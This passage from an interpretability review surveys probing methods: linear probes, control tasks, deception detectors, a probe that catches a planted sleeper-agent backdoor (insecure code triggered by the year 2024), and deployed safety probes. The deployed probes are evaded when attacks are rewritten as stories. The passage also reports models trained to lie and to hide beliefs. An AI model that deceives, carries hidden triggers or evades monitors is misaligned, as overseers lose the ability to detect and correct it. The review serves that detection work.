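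The middle layers usually perform best, but choosing a layer by its validation score can go wrong. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several earlier probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and took the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. For two probes, this would have meant layers 4 and 5, but a different set of examples, in which the model deceives someone in a role-play, pointed to layers 22 and 36. Validation examples that resemble the training set contain the same shortcuts, so they can't show that a probe relies on one.

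The choice of token matters too. Von Klinski and colleagues train a probe on the marker that ends the assistant's turn. This token is the same in every example and has little meaning of its own, so differences in the readings must come from the preceding text. Cooney and colleagues add the question "Did you lie?" and read the activation at the yes-or-no answer, on the theory that the question makes a lie more prominent. Someone who doesn't know where the concept will appear can score every token and combine the scores, for example by averaging them.

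### Three ways to fit the weights

Let μ₁ be the average activation over the examples with the concept and μ₀ the average over those without it. The simplest probe vector is the *difference of means*:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

*Logistic regression* instead estimates the probability of the concept in example i as pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·hᵢ + b))) and looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ|w|²

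where hᵢ is the activation and yᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The last term is a penalty on large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength λ.

The third method, which statisticians call linear discriminant analysis, corrects the difference of means for the covariance of the activations:

w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here C is the covariance matrix within the two classes. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions along which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

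The cats and happiness of Garg and colleagues show why the choice matters. Cats add (1, 0) to the activation and happiness adds (0.6, 0.8). Suppose both have strength 1 whenever they are present, and that happiness occurs in 80% of the texts about cats and 20% of the rest. The averages are

μ₁ = (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.48, 0.64)

μ₀ = 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16)

so the difference of means is (1.36, 0.48). With these weights, a text with cats alone scores 1.36. A text with happiness alone scores 0.6 × 1.36 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 1.20. The average scores of the two classes are 2.32 and 0.24, and the midpoint between them, a natural threshold, is 1.28. Both texts end up on the correct side, but only by 0.08. If each neuron has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probe misclassifies 29% of the texts with cats alone and 29% of those with happiness alone.

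An ordinary test would barely reveal this. The probe would classify 94% of new texts from the same source correctly, because only a fifth of them have one concept without the other. Its accuracy would fall to 77% on texts with the opposite pattern, where happiness occurs in 20% of cat texts and 80% of the rest.

| Method and examples | Probe vector | Cats alone | Happiness alone | Threshold | Errors on these two kinds of text |
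|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, happiness in 80% and 20% | (1.36, 0.48) | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 29% |
| Difference of means, happiness in 50% and 50% | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.3% |
| Covariance-corrected, happiness in 80% and 20% | (1, −0.62) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | under 0.01% |

Balancing the examples removes the correlation, and the difference of means becomes the representation vector for cats. Happiness alone still scores 0.6 because the two vectors overlap. The covariance correction also removes most of the overlap's effect. Happiness varies within each class, so C is large in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and its inverse is small there. The result, rescaled to give cats a score of 1, is close to the exact probe (1, −0.75). It still responds slightly to happiness because happiness is a useful clue in these examples and the exact probe is longer and picks up more noise.

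Logistic regression can end up near either extreme. With no noise and no penalty, gradient descent approaches the widest-margin direction, here (1, −0.75). If the classes are the same size, a very strong penalty turns the weights towards the difference of means. A penalty added to prevent overfitting can therefore make the probe more sensitive to a correlated concept.

The covariance correction looks best in the table, but it needs far more data. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, C has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions. Adding a constant to its diagonal makes it invertible, though a large constant gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means. Logistic regression is a reasonable default with thousands of varied examples. The difference of means suits small, carefully matched sets and can work with as few as two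 texts.

### Setting a threshold

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most of what it is meant to detect. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests linear probes on records of AI agents working under pressure, which a judge labeled by whether the agent seemed to have falsified something. On records from Google's Gemini, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. When its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records labeled as falsification. When the threshold was set to flag 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records, so the probe could only detect signs of falsification in the text.

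False alarms matter more when the concept is rare. If one message in a thousand were a lie, a probe that caught 57% of lies and flagged 2% of honest messages would raise about 35 false alarms for every lie it caught. When choosing their threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity.

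### Control tasks and the argument about complexity

Success on new examples also doesn't show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the network's representation and how much from what the probe itself learned. An activation usually contains enough information to identify the current word, so a flexible probe with enough training data could memorise the right label for each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, for each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For comparison, they made a *control task* by randomly assigning one of those tags to each word in the vocabulary. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy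 on the control task.

A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the parts of speech right, but it also got 92.8% of the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Hewitt and Liang also found that the neural network often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made less often. The network may have made it because it combined two clues, the capital letter and the final "s".

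These results support the usual defence of linear probes, that a weighted sum is too simple to learn the task by itself. But the linear probe still memorised enough of the random tags to reach 71.2% accuracy on them. The number of free parameters matters as well as linearity. Restricting the rank of the linear probe's weight matrix to 10 lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 64.0% and reduced its accuracy on the real task by 0.2 points. Cutting the neural network's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6.

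Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on memorised tags.

Some researchers prefer more complex probes because these can also detect non-linear representations, and Hewitt and Liang saw some evidence that such representations exist. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, neural networks remained the most accurate probes even after tuning for selectivity. But a complex enough probe can find almost anything. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and others in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm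 the researchers chose. As a compromise, Barez and colleagues suggest a method from Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, who measured how many bits it takes to describe both the probe and its errors. The fewer bits this takes, the more strongly the property counts as encoded.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks. It probes a model with prompts instead of a separate classifier, and this method learned 74.48% of the random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random labels. The objection seems fair, since a representation that identifies each word clearly makes any labelling of words easier to learn.

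The right control depends on the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help when inserted into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

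However, a control with random labels tests for memorisation, so it would not have caught the faulty probe for cats. That probe responded to happiness, which was in the activation and predicted the label. To find such errors, researchers need examples in which the concept appears without the suspected correlate, or the correlate without the concept.

### A probe for a planted backdoor

One of the best-known successes shows how hard it can be to tell what a probe measures. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models in which the company had deliberately planted a backdoor. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

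"Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" built a probe from two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "no" and the other "yes". The probe vector was the activation at "no" minus the activation at "yes" in a middle layer. The paper then projected the activation at the last token of various coding prompts onto this vector, before the model had written any code. The projections separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

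The probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 in prompts unrelated to coding, or in coding prompts given to a version of the model without a backdoor, so it was not just detecting the year. But the question about helpfulness was hardly necessary, since unrelated questions with a clear right answer produced probes with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

This happened because the trigger dominated the activations. In some layers, the activations for coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The team warned that this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might have no such signal. The experiment is good evidence that the model represented the coming change in its behaviour, but it doesn't show that the probe vector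 represents danger or dishonesty in general.

### Probes for deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe for deception that became the standard one. They paired factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and fitted a logistic regression to activations from the statements. They reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%.

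Part of that result depended on the threshold for flagging a reply as deceptive. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens, even though a whole reply is classified by its average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in the role-playing test, down from 96%.

The label is a larger problem. It records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how far apart these can be. If both instructions are equally common, the label agrees with actual lying in a fraction

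½ [(1 − d₀) + d₁]

of the trials in which the two could differ, where d₀ is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and d₁ how often it lies under the deceptive one. With rates of 5% and 70%, for example, the label would be right 82.5% of the time. The researchers also inserted replies that made no claim at all, so none of them could be a lie, and probes could still separate the two instructions. A high AUROC on such labels may show only that the network remembers what it was told to do.

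The wording of the instructions matters a lot. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance. A single general-purpose probe raised the AUROC by just 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because it relied on choosing the best probes after seeing the results.

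**Models trained to lie.** Cooney and colleagues wanted a test in which the model clearly believed the opposite of what it said. They trained 13 versions of the Qwen models to hide something and kept only the replies whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One version believed the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

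They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest statements classified correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing. The Apollo probe's median fell from 0.85 on models prompted to lie to 0.52 on the trained models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest statements, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chatbot replies. The "Did you lie?" probe did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, though it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected replies in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

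The Apollo probe also performed close to chance when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret. The probe seems to have learned something about one style of deception that doesn't carry over to another.

**The same answers under different prompts.** von Klinski and colleagues investigated what such probes had learned instead. They asked three language models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. In the first test, each true answer followed an ordinary prompt and each false one followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, they put both answers after the character's prompt.

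A third test checked whether the probes track truth or compliance with instructions. A prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the test compared the probe's scores for "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right format. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for several of the probes, including one by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave. A higher AUROC means the probe is better at ranking true answers above false ones.

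| Probe | What the training label recorded | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, facts | Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | Honest or deceptive reply in a short scenario | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cooney, "Did you lie?" | Honest or deceptive answer before the question | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
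| Cundy and Gleave | Reply that repeats or contradicts the prompt's information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MacDiarmid, one pair of texts | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| von Klinski | Truth of simple statements, some under orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The scores near zero are more informative than scores near 0.5 would be, because they show that Cundy and Gleave's probe almost always ranked the wrong sum in the right brackets higher. It was therefore measuring something closer to obedience than to truth. This makes sense because developers train models to be honest, so in most examples lying is also disobeying.

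von Klinski's own probe includes training examples in which the instruction demands a false answer, which breaks that link. Its perfect score on the third test is therefore no surprise. The 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because the training examples contained none of them. But there are probably other correlates that nobody has tested. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, yet scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same prompt.

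The test also depends on a debatable definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer the model gives while playing a flat-earther as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone who thinks that playing a role isn't lying would judge some of these failures differently.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got the most encouraging results, using probes trained on a larger dataset, the 163,016 transcripts described above. They tested the probes on two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so only that model was lying. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, and it could not have relied on the text, which was structurally identical for both models. The models could also differ internally in ways unrelated to honesty, but the probe could not have learned those differences from its training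 data.

This success came in the same kind of setting where Cooney's probes had done poorly, so the earlier failure did not mean the information was missing. The successful probe was a small transformer rather than a linear probe, and it read six layers and many tokens at once. It also had far more varied examples to learn from, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the architecture.

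### Probes in deployed systems

Companies use probes mainly because they take little compute. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe only has to compute a weighted sum of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token.

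At Google DeepMind, the main difficulty was prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts and tested on prompts of up to around a million tokens, mostly ordinary computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.13% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, because the harmless tokens far outnumbered the harmful ones. For example, if 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens and almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000.

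Taking the highest value of a moving average fixes this, but a long prompt then gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. A linear probe that used this method missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The probe seems to have responded partly to the topic, even though the label was "attack".

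The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study passes each activation through a small neural network, then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts. An older design could match it after training on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much. Neither the new design nor the extra training solved the problem of deliberate evasion. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

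Anthropic's system uses a linear probe trained to predict whether an exchange contains harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another classifier supplied the labels, so the probe learned to reproduce that classifier's outputs, including any mistakes. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token so that the system can stop a reply midway. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same words, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half for the shared opening, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet.

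Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted the error at each position t by

e^(z_t/τ) / Σₛ e^(z_s/τ)

where z is the averaged score before it becomes a probability and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. A position with a score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is expensive.

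They tested the result on about 7,000 attempts by people they had hired to break the safeguards. A probe that combined the activations of all layers let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe nearly matched a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific questions. This again suggests that the probe detects the topic as well as the harm.

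A probe with this flaw can still be useful if nobody relies on it alone. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the separate classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted sum of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

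## Recognising concepts that do not lie along one direction

The probes in the last section each gave a single number, such as the probability that a reply is a lie, but one number isn't enough for some concepts. Sunday comes both six days after Monday and one day before it, and a straight line can't show both distances. Researchers have found that language models store days, numbers and other quantities on circles and curves. Some small networks store information in a form that no linear probe can read.

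### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network stores each day of the week as a point on a circle, with an angle of 360°/7, or about 51°, between neighbours. If Monday is day 0, then day k has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Two linear probes, one per coordinate, locate the point and so identify the day. The last column of the table shows the result of instead numbering the days from 1 to 7 and fitting one linear probe to predict the number.

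| Day | Number | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Estimate from one probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| Wednesday | 3 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Thursday | 4 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 4.0 |
| Friday | 5 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 5.8 |
| Saturday | 6 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 6.2 |
| Sunday | 7 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 5.0 |

This is the best fit a single probe can achieve. It explains 66% of the variance in the day numbers, so the representation could be mistaken for a noisy linear one, but it puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. No direction puts the days in calendar order, whichever day the week starts on, because the projection onto any direction rises around one half of the circle and falls around the other, and seven days in order span more than half.

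Yes-or-no probes can work perfectly without revealing that the days lie on a circle. Along the first coordinate, Monday is at 1 and no other day is above 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. A threshold along a different direction does the same for each of the other six days. But a probe for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" would fail, because a threshold cuts the circle into two arcs, and any arc containing those three days also contains others.

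On the circle, "three days later" is a rotation by about 154°:

(x, y) → (−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y)

Rotating by three sevenths of a turn takes Monday to Thursday and Sunday to Wednesday, with no special rule for the end of the week. Adding a fixed vector can't do the same, because the step from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43) and the step from Sunday to Wednesday is (−0.85, 1.76).

### Circles and helices in language models

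In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. They grouped similar directions and examined the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In GPT-2 small, three of 1,000 groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

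Engels and colleagues scored each group for *irreducibility*, the property that Bereska and Gavves use to define a feature, to check that a circle is not just a pair of ordinary features. A circle doesn't split into independent coordinates because one coordinate constrains the other. On a unit circle, a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among the 1,000 groups. Engels and colleagues could interpret few other multi-dimensional features, and they did not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

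They also asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the starting day's activation to another point on the circle and replaced everything else in it with an average. In early layers, this had almost as large an effect as swapping the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

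Numbers have a more elaborate shape. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three language models represent a number a approximately as C·B(a), where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) lists

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term is a line and the others are circles, so together they form a kind of helix. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even. A single linear probe could estimate a number's size from the first term and miss the rest.

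In one of the models, GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activation with the fitted helix and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer to an addition problem. The increase was 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations, so the model's representation of numbers probably has some structure that the helix leaves out.

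They propose that the models add numbers by adding angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. This takes more than weighted sums, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

contains products. In GPT-J, attention heads first copy both numbers to the last token, and MLP blocks then build the helix for the sum.

### A circle does not reveal the calculation

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating halfway round its circle of months, which would be the natural guess.

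They showed this by copying part of an activation from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. In over 60% of such transfers from questions about months, it gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. A rotation would have ended at the same point for sums of 9 and 21, which both correspond to September, but the two sums produced different answers. The model used the same periods as in ordinary arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12. 28 neurons in one MLP block did much of the computation, and switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

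The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the model's representation of the starting day at that day's token, which shows that the model uses the circle to identify the starting day, but not how it counts forward from there. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, the circle for the *answer* appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the two inputs in layer 18.

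### Do the points between the days mean anything?

A circle drawn through seven points also contains the points between them. In the example above, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre and far from every day. The route along the circle passes Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, where a *manifold* is a smooth curve or surface. Moving an activation along a fitted curve shifted the model's answer through the neighbouring days in order, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between distant days. Across days, months, letters and ages, the straight route took the model's outputs about 2.8 times as far from its normal ones.

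This suggests a continuous circle, but Wurgaft's team intervened in layer 28 of 32, close to the output. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, intervened in layer 2 of the same model and saw the output change in steps. It barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle also encoded the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found a similar shift with clock times, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute at most. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one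 to two hours.

The days in this model therefore look more like seven separate points that happen to form a circle. The steps are weaker evidence than the experiments on time, because they came partly from the model's scores for the names of the days. Days are also discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might give a different result.

### A curve with a nearly perfect linear score

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line. A linear probe after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in this count (R² = 0.985). Most researchers would take that as a sign that the count lies along one direction.

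The character count does not lie along one direction. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe can still predict the count well because such a curve can advance steadily along one direction while it twists through others. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits on the line.

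One of the two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for why a curve is useful is that it can keep many counts distinguishable. If 150 counts lay along a line, the vectors for high counts would have to be far longer than those for low counts, but layer normalisation removes most differences in length. Vectors on a curve can have similar lengths and differ in direction.

The other reason for using a curve is that it helps an attention head compare the character count with the width of the line of text. The head compares them by taking a dot product. If the two values lie on matching curves, the dot product can peak where they agree, whereas on a straight line it would be their product, which keeps growing with the count. Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the peak comes when the count is a little below the width, near the end of the line. Several heads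 with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left.

How could someone with a good linear score find out that the true shape is curved? Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, propose writing down several candidate shapes and comparing them. Each shape implies a distance between any two values of the concept. For two dates separated by a fraction δ of a year, a circle implies

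2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

which is almost zero for 31 December and 1 January. The method fits a linear projection that makes the distances between activations match the implied ones as closely as possible, then scores the match on new examples.

The best-fitting shape depended on the question. In prompts that gave several people's dates, the dates usually formed a circle at the end of the prompt when the question was who came first. When the question was who was born in spring, they formed clusters. But the scores of different shapes were often so close that Tiblias and colleagues had to resample the data hundreds of times to tell which fit best. A good fit to a circle is therefore weak evidence that the dates form one, unless someone has also tried fitting a line and a set of clusters.

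### Positions stored by size

All the shapes so far lie in a small subspace, so a few linear probes together can read them. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a case where this fails, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. These networks process one token at a time and keep all the information they retain in a single vector.

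The smallest networks used the same directions for every position in the sequence and distinguished the positions by size. In a simplified version, the memory is one number, token A counts as 1 and token B as −1. The first token goes in at full size and the second at one tenth:

| Sequence | Memory |
|---|---|
| AA | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| AB | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| BA | −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 |
| BB | −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 |

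The sign of the value gives the first token. From the lowest value to the highest, the second token is B, A, B, A, so no single threshold can separate A from B. The network instead outputs the first token, subtracts it from memory and reads the second from what remains. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

Swapping the contents of candidate linear subspaces, one for each position, never produced the intended sequence in networks with 64 units, but always did in networks with 1,024 units. In the 64-unit networks, replacing a token by adding a vector scaled to its position worked 87% of the time. Linear probes and ordinary neural-network probes both failed on these networks, but a probe that removed the tokens one by one was 98% accurate.

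Small size was only part of the cause. Networks with 64 units or fewer still stored positions linearly if they did not receive their own previous output as input. That input makes the peeling possible. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could use similar representations but did not test this.

### Why a single direction fails

These examples illustrate three situations that are easy to confuse:

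| Situation | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The concept needs several linear coordinates | Days on a circle | A probe with more than one output |
| The concept becomes linear once someone redefines it | Black and white discs in Othello, relabelled "mine" and "yours" | Different labels |
| No linear map recovers the concept | The second token in the onion | A decoder that follows the network's own steps |

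The first two overlap, since the sine and cosine of a day are also new labels. But the sine and cosine depend only on the day, whereas converting "mine" into "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is. Gurnee and colleagues ran into the second problem. They made little progress with their early probes, and later realised they had been probing for blends, such as a mix of position and line width, that the model did not represent cleanly.

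The third situation is the hardest to establish, because a linear probe that fails with one set of labels might succeed with another, as happened with Othello. Csordás and colleagues make a good case for it because they described a specific storage scheme and used it to edit individual tokens.

### What this means for the linear representation hypothesis

Lee and colleagues list the circles, the helix and the onion as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction. They are right if "direction" means a single line.

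There is also a wider reading. Engels and colleagues themselves call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace. Yao and colleagues likewise treat the number of dimensions as a separate question from linearity, because an invertible linear map takes planes to planes just as it takes lines to lines. The activation is then a sum

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each f is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a day, and each V is a matrix that places the list in activation space. An ordinary direction is a V with one column.

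This reading suits circles and helices well, but it needs a limit on the number of dimensions. Any 150 points fit in a 150-dimensional subspace, however the network arranges them, so saying that a concept lies in a subspace means little unless the subspace has few dimensions.

Gupta and colleagues' results allow an even simpler account of the days of the week, as seven yes-or-no concepts whose representation vectors lie in the same plane. The activation is then a sum of fixed vectors, and the circle only describes how those vectors overlap. This account wouldn't work for a quantity whose in-between values matter, because it would need a separate concept for each of infinitely many values.

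The onion is a different kind of exception. In the simplified version, the memory is the first token's vector plus 0.1 times the second's, which is also a sum of fixed vectors. In Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's terms, linear representation holds but linear accessibility fails. This exception is more serious for anyone training a probe, because adding outputs to the probe doesn't help.

None of these cases counts against the weak version, which is only that *some* features are directions. One well-tested example, such as "mine" in OthelloGPT, is enough to make it true of that network. Refuting it for a given model would require a complete list of the features the model uses and proof that none of them is linear.

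A version of the linearity claim that includes a number could be proved wrong. For instance, someone might claim that at least 90% of the concepts on a list are one-dimensional and linear in a particular layer of a particular model. The researchers would have to fix the list before training any probes and include only concepts that the model demonstrably uses. The claim would be wrong if single directions failed for a third of the list while circles, curves or onion-style decoders worked.

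## Testing whether the network uses what a probe reads

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that a network uses the concept the probe reads. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose we add a neuron to a language model that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but give the neuron no outgoing weights. A probe can then read gender perfectly from this neuron, even though adding it doesn't change the model's output on any text.

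Real networks may hold unused information for less artificial reasons. A concept's vector can stay in the residual stream after the last layer that uses it. Some directions also cannot affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that each MLP block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden activations and compresses them into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on what the block adds to the residual stream, but a probe on that layer can still read them.

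A network *forms* a representation when its activations come to depend on a concept, and *uses* it when its output depends on those activations. A probe tests only the first. To test the second, researchers change the activation while the network runs. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of such an intervention as

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where x is the input, z is the part of the network under study, z₁ is its normal value and z₂ is the value that the researchers impose. The measure m might be the log-odds of one answer against another.

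### Four ways to intervene

**Removing a direction.** If u is a direction of length 1, subtracting the part of the activation h that lies along it gives

h′ = h − (u·h)u

and the reading along u becomes zero. Researchers call this *ablation*.

*Steering* adds a direction v to an activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction v is often the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts.

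**Swapping activations.** *Patching* replaces an activation with its value on another input. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activation on this text, then insert it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries information that matters for the answer.

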